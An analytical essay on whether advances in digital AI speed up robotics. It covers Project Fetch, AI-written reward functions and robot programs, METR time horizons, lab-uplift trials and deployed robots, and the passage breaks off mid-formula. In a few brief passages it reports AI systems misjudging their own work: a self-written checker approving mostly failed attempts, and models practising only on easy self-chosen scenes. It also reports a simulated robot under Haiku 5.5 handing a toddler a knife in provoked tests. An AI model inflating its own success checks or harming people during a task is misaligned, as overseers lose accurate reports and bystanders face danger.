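*Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 trial in which Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The company split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write their own program for driving it, track its position and detect the ball. The last task was to make the robot fetch the ball by itself. In one day, the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

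Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, so the measured gap probably understates Claude's help. Once connected, the team without Claude was faster at writing a driving program and at tracking the robot's position, but the other team's driving program was easier to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

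The totals are weak evidence because there were only two teams. If Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would still have been faster about half the time. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic concedes that losing it may have disoriented them more than it would other people. The details of the day are better evidence, because language models are known to be good at picking the right method out of unreliable documentation.

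Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, as described in a second *Project Fetch* report. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The table compares the model's three trials with the two human teams' results on the four tasks that both teams completed.

| | Time on four tasks | Total lines of code |
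|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.1, the model that had helped the first team, could not get past the connection step alone. The second phase showed how much the model had improved. It did not measure uplift, or how much a team would gain from using the model, because no new group of people worked with or without Opus 4.7.

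Ilie and colleagues state that the improvement came from general scaling and that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, this is a clear case of digital progress causing physical progress. Outsiders cannot check the statement, and it does not rule out some robot-related training. But it is plausible, because most of these tasks are ordinary software work, such as opening a data stream or running an object detector, and AI companies train their models heavily for such work.

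For the same reason, a 19-fold gain in speed on these tasks does not mean robots will improve 19 times faster. Suppose this kind of programming takes 30 of the 100 days needed to develop a robot for some job. If AI makes the programming 20 times faster, the project still takes 71.5 days, which is 1.4 times faster overall. The tiny sample matters less for the second phase than for the first, since a gap this large is unlikely to result from picking unusually slow people.

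### Why the ball did not come home

Opus 4.7 failed at the last task, as the human programmers had. Its program could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller could do this after some practice. After each nudge, they compared where the ball went with where they wanted it to go, and adjusted the next nudge. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result of each action is used to choose the next.

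Small errors add up without such a loop. Suppose every nudge moves the ball one metre, but 10 degrees too far to the left. After five nudges, the ball is 87 centimetres off course. A person who notices the first error can aim 10 degrees further right from then on and keep the ball within about 17 centimetres of the line.

The hard part of programming this loop is working out how to turn each observed error into a better push. The slowness of language models does not explain the failure, because a program can run the loop much faster than a person. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience managed it, so the robot was physically capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it too, given more time and supporting software. Anthropic had not published a third phase by early December 2026.

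Claude has aligned a laser in the laboratory, which is easier than working with a rolling ball because the laser stays still while the model computes its next adjustment. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, software that lets AI agents operate scientific instruments and factory machines. During testing, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it learned the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

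Claude also needed help from researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech to see that foam in the samples was causing errors. It had treated the errors as software bugs, though any laboratory technician would recognise the problem. Writing code that runs a machine is evidently a separate skill from recognising what has gone wrong in the material the machine handles.

### AI as a robotics engineer

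The Project Fetch robot could already walk. Digital skill would matter more to robotics if models could also help robots learn new movements. One way is to write the reward function, the formula that scores each attempt when a robot practises in simulation. A simple one for running might be

*r* = *v* − 0.1*e* − 10*f*,

where *v* is forward speed, *e* is the energy used, and *f* is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. The robot learns whatever scores best, which may not be what the engineer wanted. If the penalty for falling is too small, it may learn to throw itself forward, and if the penalties are too large, it may learn to stand still. Engineers therefore spend a lot of time adjusting reward functions.

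Eureka, an early system for automating this work, had a language model write the reward function. A separate program then trained the robot, and the model used statistics from the training to improve the function. RoboGen, from about the same time, had models write simulated scenes for robots to practise in. *RF-Agent* (2026) reports that Eureka's reward functions performed less than half as well as human experts' on some simulated tasks, while a newer method beat the experts on nearly all tasks.

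Models still benefit when a person tells them what good performance looks like. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used AI-written reward functions to train drivers for a racing video game. When people gave feedback between rounds, all ten runs produced a driver that stayed within set limits on collisions and leaving the track, compared with three of ten without that feedback. The best drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, an AI driver that experts had designed.

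*MimicAgent* (2026) has coding agents write a rough path for the body and feet of a four-legged robot instead of a reward function. The robot learns to follow the path in simulation, and the resulting policies also worked on real robots. The paper argues that describing a motion is far easier than designing a good reward, for both people and language models. Following the path requires low-level control, which is where language models do worst when they control robots directly, but here they contributed to it by writing code in advance.

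A coding agent can also write the whole control program. In *RHO* (2026), Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues had an agent edit a program over many rounds, test each version in simulation, and keep the versions that did best on at least some tasks. The finished program needed no language model to write or correct its code while the robot was working. On tasks from LIBERO-PRO with changed positions or instructions, it succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 12.8% for the VLA π0.5. On another set of tasks, it scored 70.0%. The previous best system scored 68.3%, but it could call a language model up to 66 times per attempt, and it scored 24% when limited to a single round. Doing the slow reasoning beforehand is therefore one way to avoid the speed problem.

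### Do better digital models make better robot engineers?

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models that program robots, and it also tests whether digital and physical capabilities are independent across systems. The researchers gave five models tools for locating objects and calculating joint movements, and an hour or two per task to write and test a program. The 330 simulated tasks were in five groups. The table shows each model's results on the hardest group, 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, alongside its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

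| Model | Intelligence Index | Success on hardest tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34 | 18.3 |

The models ranked in the same order as on the index in four of the five groups of tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, five models with a tie for last place would match the index order by chance in one group out of 60, although the four matches are not independent. The match is closer than on the humanoid test, where two models with equal index scores finished 17 points apart. The index is still a poor guide to the size of the differences, since the top two models here are one point apart on the index but 15 points apart in robot success.

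DeepSeek V4 Flash cannot process images, so the programs it wrote used an image tool to outline the named object and a depth camera to locate it. With these tools, it beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can process images, on the hardest tasks. A model therefore needs little perception of its own to program a robot if other software supplies it. The programs had more trouble grasping objects than locating them. Where they recorded how far the gripper had closed, it had closed without gripping anything in 78% of failed attempts and 18% of successful ones.

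Wang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 produce training data for π0.5 by using its programs to demonstrate tasks. Among the hardest tasks, π0.5 then succeeded 94.0% of the time on those with at least 300 successful demonstrations and 20.8% of the time on those with fewer than 50. Harder tasks produce fewer successful demonstrations, so the amount of data explains only part of this gap. Of 305 tasks, π0.5 did better than the demonstrating program on only 15. AI-written programs can therefore supply some of the data that robots lack, but mostly for tasks the programs can already do. After the researchers moved the camera, however, π0.5 still succeeded 69% of the time, while the programs' success rate fell to 9%.

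An agent can perform poorly because it misjudges its own results. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The checker approved 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them, so the robot often stopped when it should have tried again. That run's final success rate was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

A similar weakness appeared on real robots. Wang and colleagues let models practise five tasks on a pair of robot arms, for up to 12 hours each. On most tasks, practice ended early after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten test scenes, which a person had set up. During practice, the models had reset the scene themselves and seldom created difficult starting positions. For example, in a task that involved sliding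 a T-shaped block onto a target, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the NVIDIA system that learned to install graphics cards, used a similar block task. All three coding agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. People helped set up the automatic resets and checks beforehand.

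Even so, coding agents have produced some impressive physical skills. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.1 spent two and a half hours programming a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of π three times, at about five keys a second, with one mistake in total. Like playing the toy piano in the humanoid test, typing requires no grip. The agent learned entirely on the real hand, which later proved hard to simulate accurately.

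These studies are strong evidence against causal independence in robot programming, but weaker evidence about robotics as a whole. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, built a system that trains robots without human supervision. In the one case measured, it did not select better versions of the robot's network than a person did. Its advantage was that it saved labour, because the person could leave.

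### Guiding a person's hands

A person has what robots lack, including sensitive fingers and a lifetime of practice using them. If the robot's body and the control of it were the only obstacles to AI doing skilled manual work, a novice with good AI instructions should be able to do that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

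So few people in either group finished that the trial cannot rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. AI most likely gave a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

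The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models did far better than novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so they cannot show exactly how much of the benefit was lost in the laboratory.

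One likely reason for the loss is that text describes a movement without showing it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Clean technique and the look of healthy cells are probably easier to learn from a video. But the difficulty of putting such skills into words cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected this to make growing cells difficult, yet 55% of the people without AI and 69% of those with it succeeded.

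Some of the obstacles were digital. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice a mistake or ask a better question. Two fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a photo, so the models had no images of their work. The trial's results therefore depend on the model's knowledge, the person's ability to use it and their manual skill.

The models are also old. The trial began in June 2025, and four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a post by one of its researchers published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026). A lot can change in ten months, as Project Fetch shows. A new trial might find a larger effect, particularly if the models could watch people work.

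Models have difficulty watching a physical task. *Omni-Life* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to watch someone assemble a toy car and point out any mistakes. It commented within the first second but missed the five-second window for saying that a part was on backwards. Models can also know the right answer and still misread the scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios. But when one of them, Haiku 5.5, controlled a simulated robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

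Small trials of AI guidance for manual tasks have had mixed results. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 70% of people succeeded on their first attempt with AI guidance, compared with 29% using paper instructions and 20% with no help. But people with AI guidance made mistakes on 16% of steps, only slightly less than the 18% for people using paper. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), which had only eight participants, found no effect on assembly time or the number of failed stages.

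Medical training provides larger trials. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 randomised trials and found that AI-assisted training beat traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive skills. Systems that analyse images did better than language models, which fits the popularity of YouTube in the biology trial. However, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a review of three trials with 281 participants, found no significant difference in technique between students coached by a computer and students taught by an expert. Computer coaching that matches an expert's teaching is still useful when experts are scarce. Many of these systems are specialised for a few procedures, so their success shows that AI can improve manual skill, but not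 that general digital ability does.

Hong and colleagues also collected predictions for the biology trial, which bear on forecasting independence. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Language models had by then started to beat biology experts on written tests, and the forecasters probably gave those results too much weight. They also overestimated the people without AI, so some of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is. In contrast, anyone who judged Claude's future with robots by its failure to connect to one in August 2025 would have underestimated the AI.

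## Trends in digital and physical performance over time

A forecaster needs many years of scores on comparable tasks for each kind of capability to find out whether physical progress speeds up when digital progress does. Researchers have a good series of scores for software and a rough one for driving, but none for handling objects.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR tracks digital progress with the time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

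METR developed the measure for software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and driving. For the digital tests, METR assumed that

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β log₂(*h* / *t*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *P* is 50%. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 35% of two-hour tasks. Where METR had only an overall score for a test, it assumed the same β and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. (For multiple-choice tests it also allowed for guessing.)

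Models' time horizons in software, mathematics and science ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap equals 5.6 doublings, or just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

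Computer use is entirely digital, but some of its failures resemble those of robots. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the model had planned the steps correctly. Inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the poor results, since models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the underlying structure of a web page. Gaps this large exist within digital work, so a large gap between coding and robotics is not in itself evidence that the two are independent, and growth rates are more informative.

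### The driving data

Driving is the only physical task for which METR discusses a growth rate, and that rate is unusually slow. The time horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

METR calculated the driving horizon differently from the others. It started with the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles an hour. Suppose a car averages 60 miles between disengagements. The 30 city miles take 60 minutes and the 30 highway miles take 30, for 90 minutes in total. If a disengagement is equally likely in every minute,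 the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/90). This falls to 50% at 90 × ln 2 = 62 minutes, which is the car's time horizon.

These figures depend on drivers' choices. METR notes that people may use the system only where they expect it to work. If they try it on harder roads as it improves, the data will understate its progress. Cautious drivers may also take over unnecessarily. METR is more concerned that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, does not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's system and may not hold for the best self-driving systems.

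A driving horizon also means something different from a software horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a long task should be hard to split up. An hour of driving is more like sixty one-minute drives in a row. But this difference does not account for the slower growth of the driving horizon, because the odds of failure on a fixed task also fall more slowly in driving. Under METR's formula, three doublings in a year reduce the odds of failing a given software task by a factor of about six, while Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year reduce the odds of a disengagement on a short drive by a factor of only 1.5.

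Another possible explanation is that the driving data come from real roads, while all the other series come from benchmarks. METR does not know whether AI improves more slowly at real tasks than at benchmarks. If AI does, Tesla's slow progress may have little to do with driving being physical. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its coding agents' success rate at real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In METR's formula, with β at 0.6, these gains correspond to doubling times of 4.0 and 3.3 months. The true β for OpenAI's tasks may be different, but AI seems to be improving about as fast at real digital work as at the benchmarks.

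### The software trend since 2025

METR originally found that software horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks to its tests, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so even in software the estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are tested.

METR updated its estimates again on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

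The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

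But doublings of the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in between may come from crossing this easier range. If so, the surge that robots missed was smaller than the chart suggests.

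### Robots that handle objects

The closest thing to a trend in handling objects is a pair of results from one company. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. *GEN-1* followed in April 2026, with more than 500,000 hours. The table shows success rates on three tasks, as reported by the company.

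| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds compared with 34 for GEN-0, and it needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The rise in success rate from 64% to 99% cut failures from 36 in 100 attempts to one. The dataset less than doubled, so extra data probably does not explain all the improvement. Generalist also used more computing power, improved its training methods, let the robots learn from experience and changed how the model runs. With only two models to compare, outsiders cannot tell which of these changes mattered most.

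Generalist's GEN-1 result also doesn't give a reliable growth rate, because nobody knows β for robot tasks and because Generalist chose which tasks to show. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on everything it tried. With β at 0.6, going from 64% to 99% in five months would amount to 6.7 doublings in METR's formula, or one about every three weeks. Robots would then be improving nearly five times as fast as software, which is hard to believe.

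Generalist's claim that robot performance improves predictably with data is potentially more useful to forecasters. It found that a model's error in predicting recorded movements follows

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α,

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*_c and α are constants that differ from task to task. If α were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. In November 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would need about 16 years to enlarge its dataset 32-fold. The company said that collection was speeding up, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that a scaling law gives no dates without an estimate of how fast the data will grow. Generalist also found that success on real robots rose with more pretraining.

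Xiaomi used a similar approach for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which it pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, people made these recordings using hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, mostly with no robot present. Xiaomi's results also cannot be read as a series over time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the paper on the previous model, reports real-robot tests of taking apart Lego and folding towels. Xiaomi designed the newer model to follow commands in unfamiliar places, which calls for different tests.

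Companies can avoid choosing favourable tasks by letting an outsider set them. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at household challenges that Benjie Holson proposed, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. Its robots did the gold task in three categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They could not hang up an inside-out dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. By the company's own count, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks.

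Physical Intelligence also trained a standard VLM on the tasks, without the robot pretraining its own model had received. This version completed none of them and averaged 9% progress. What a VLM learns from text and images was not enough here, even with several hours of demonstrations for each task. But Physical Intelligence's own model is a VLA, so the comparison shows how much robot data added, not how much the VLM contributed.

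However, the Robot Olympics are a poor measure of progress over time. Physical Intelligence says no earlier robot had demonstrated these tasks, so almost any success looks like a rise from zero.

A consistent series is much easier to keep for software than for robots. When METR changed its tests in January 2026, it could run 14 existing language models on the new tasks. To do the same for robots, a tester would need the old machines in working order and the same grippers and objects. Simulation avoids this problem but leaves out some of the physical difficulty. Companies also change how they present their results. Generalist promotes its latest model, GEN-1.5, for its ability to learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, a figure that can't be added to the series from 64% to 99%.

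Human working time may also be the wrong measure of task difficulty for robots. It works for software because longer tasks are usually harder. Turning a key takes a person only a few seconds but is difficult for a robot. Walking through a warehouse is fairly easy for a robot, even though it takes longer. METR collected scores for RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, but left for future work whether its longer tasks are harder for AI.

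### Why two rising lines are not evidence of a link

Even if researchers had a good series for robots, comparing it with the one for software could easily mislead them. In this invented example, digital and physical skill both grow for four years:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital doublings that year | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical doublings that year | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
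| Total digital doublings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total physical doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Yearly gains in digital and physical skill are uncorrelated, so a good year for digital skill is no more likely than a bad one to be a good year for physical skill. Both average 1.5 doublings a year. Digital skill differs from this average by −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and physical skill by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero.

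But the correlation between the totals, including the starting point, is 22.6 / √(22.8 × 23.2) = 0.98. It is this high only because both totals keep rising, and a child's height over the same four years would correlate with either total almost as well. A chart that shows both software horizons and robot success rates rising is therefore no evidence that they are connected.

Researchers can avoid this trap by comparing changes instead of totals, but they would need about 29 pairs of changes, or more than seven years of quarterly scores, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Generalist's two models provide only one change. Very steady growth also makes a link harder to detect, because there are no distinct fast and slow periods to compare.

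If robot developers take a year to make use of better language models, digital progress in one year should be compared with physical progress in the next. In the example, which uses made-up numbers, this raises the correlation from zero to 0.5 but leaves only three pairs. A researcher who tries several delays and reports only the best result will often find a link that doesn't exist.

### Common causes

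A genuine correlation between yearly changes could still have a cause other than digital skill helping robots. Suppose that

*d* = *c* + *u* and *p* = *c* + *v*,

where *d* and *p* are digital and physical progress in a given year, *c* is the effect of something they share, such as cheaper chips, and *u* and *v* are unrelated influences on each. If *c*, *u* and *v* vary equally, the correlation between *d* and *p* is 0.5, even though neither affects the other.

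Better chips are a plausible common cause of progress in digital and physical AI. In Generalist's experiments, robot models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as their training data grew, while models with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. If robots need large models, cheaper computing helps both robots and chatbots. Investment can also raise both kinds of capability, by paying for language models and for people to record movements for training robots. General methods such as the transformer can improve both as well.

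But some of these common causes are results of digital progress. Researchers developed the transformer, for example, to translate text. If investors funded robots because chatbots succeeded, that is also an effect of digital progress on physical progress. These spillovers count against causal independence even when no robot uses anything a language model has learned. GEN-1 may be an example. It inherited no skill at language or code, but Generalist describes the design of its predecessor, GEN-0, as building on the strengths of vision and language models.

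A development that sped up digital progress without directly affecting robots would help separate direct effects from common causes, and Anthropic may provide such a case. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

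If robots now improve faster too, and growth in chips and funding cannot explain it, that would be evidence that digital progress drives physical progress. If robots keep improving at their old pace for several years, shared causes probably explain more of their past improvement. Anthropic's test scores began to rise faster around October 2025, six months before GEN-1 came out. But without a longer record for robots, nobody can tell whether GEN-1 was a sign of faster progress or an ordinary step forward.

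## What deployed robots and vehicles can do

Some robots and vehicles have been in commercial use for years, so they have a longer record than GEN-1 or any other recent robot model. That record is very uneven. Driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but as of early 2026 no robot could assemble a flat-pack dressing table.

### What deployment proves

A machine's record at work shows how reliable it is, which a demonstration cannot do. A video of a robot packing 100 boxes without a mistake could show a robot that fails on 3% of boxes, since such a robot would complete a run like that about once in 20 tries. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which a busy warehouse robot could achieve within days.

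Some faults take longer to appear. Understanding AI (2026) describes humanoids from Agility Robotics that had been in the field for a while and fell over whenever they crouched, because a leg failed. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

But deployment depends on safety and cost as well as skill. Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers in case they fall on someone. The price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work, so a capable machine may stay in the laboratory because it is too expensive to set up. A machine can also be in use without being profitable. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes the robotaxi company Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of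 $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

The number of machines in use is also a poor guide to their skill. Amazon has more than a million robots, but BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* describes them doing very different jobs. One type follows a grid on the warehouse floor and carries shelves to a worker, while some other types work in only one building.

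### Epoch AI's review

*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), grades robots on 14 tasks in three domains as of February 2026. For each task, it grades the best autonomous robot of any shape.

| Grade | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
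| Significant limits in the lab: single skills work, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab: most of the task works in controlled settings | Sorting packages | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment: real use in a limited area or role | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
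| Production deployment: commercial use of proven value | Picking varied items | | Inspecting things underwater |

Robots were in real use for all three navigation tasks but only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, nearly all of which involve handling objects.

Part of this gap comes from how Rivière and Denain defined and graded the tasks. A cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas an underwater robot passes if it can film a pipe. Carrying a person through a building received a pilot grade because several machines could do most of the task between them, although no single robot could do all of it. Cleaning a kitchen received a low grade partly because no single robot could do all of it. They also inferred that underwater robots are highly reliable because companies keep using them, so that grade is not independent evidence of reliability.

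Robots would still fall short under different task definitions. The task of inserting small objects, for example, requires a robot to handle keys or cards it has not trained on, which no demonstration showed. But even in the demonstrations, robots were typically three to five times slower than people, and their reliability was often low or unclear.

### Four tasks compared

Warehouse picking is the one handling task with the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that senses force, moves items as different as books and bags of Skittles in and out of fabric shelves at close to human speed. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists and put the reliability of such systems at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times at 99% and 5 times at 99.9%.

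Vulcan, however, can handle only about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores, according to Digital Commerce 360. Amazon uses it for the top rows of the shelves, about eight feet up, and for items just above the floor, and leaves the rest to its staff. People also step in when Vulcan cannot manage an item. Its reliability therefore depends partly on which tasks Amazon gives it.

How well a robot performs also depends on the kind of movement. *Stow*, a 2025 paper on a robot that packs items into similar fabric shelves, analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, all checked by human observers. It found that the robot did best when it put an item into free space, and worse when it had to sweep other items aside. The warehouse and the robot's hardware were the same in both cases, so the extra contact probably explains the difference.

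Laundry folding gets harder as the items vary more. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded over 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. An inside-out T-shirt took about 20 times as long. Rivière and Denain graded the task as validated in the lab, despite DYNA's commercial towel folding, because no company used robots to fold the full range of ordinary clothes for customers. Most of these figures come from the companies, and so does the 99.1% figure that Sunday Robotics reports for Memo.

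Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. To pass the test, a robot would have to build something like IKEA's Nordkisa dressing table, without having trained on that product, in at most four times as long as a person takes. In the closest attempt, a UC Berkeley robot held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip.

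Food delivery is further along than furniture assembly or laundry, although the robot has to travel at least 500 metres through public streets or the air. Wheeled robots had delivered for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones were delivering in Charlotte and Dallas. All of these services cover small areas. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, so some of the reliability comes from human oversight.

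### Why ten centimetres matters

According to Rivière and Denain, robots are better at navigating than at handling objects because navigation allows larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass.

Picking up a glass can require more precision than going through a doorway. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side of a 90-centimetre doorway, so an error of 10 centimetres does no harm, and the robot can correct its course before the next doorway. If its gripper opens to 10 centimetres and the glass is 7 centimetres wide, the gripper has only 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side. With an error of 2 centimetres, a finger hits the glass and may knock it over. With an error of 10 centimetres, the gripper misses the glass.

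After contact, the tolerance becomes much smaller, because errors in position turn into errors in force. As a rough approximation,

*F* = *kx*,

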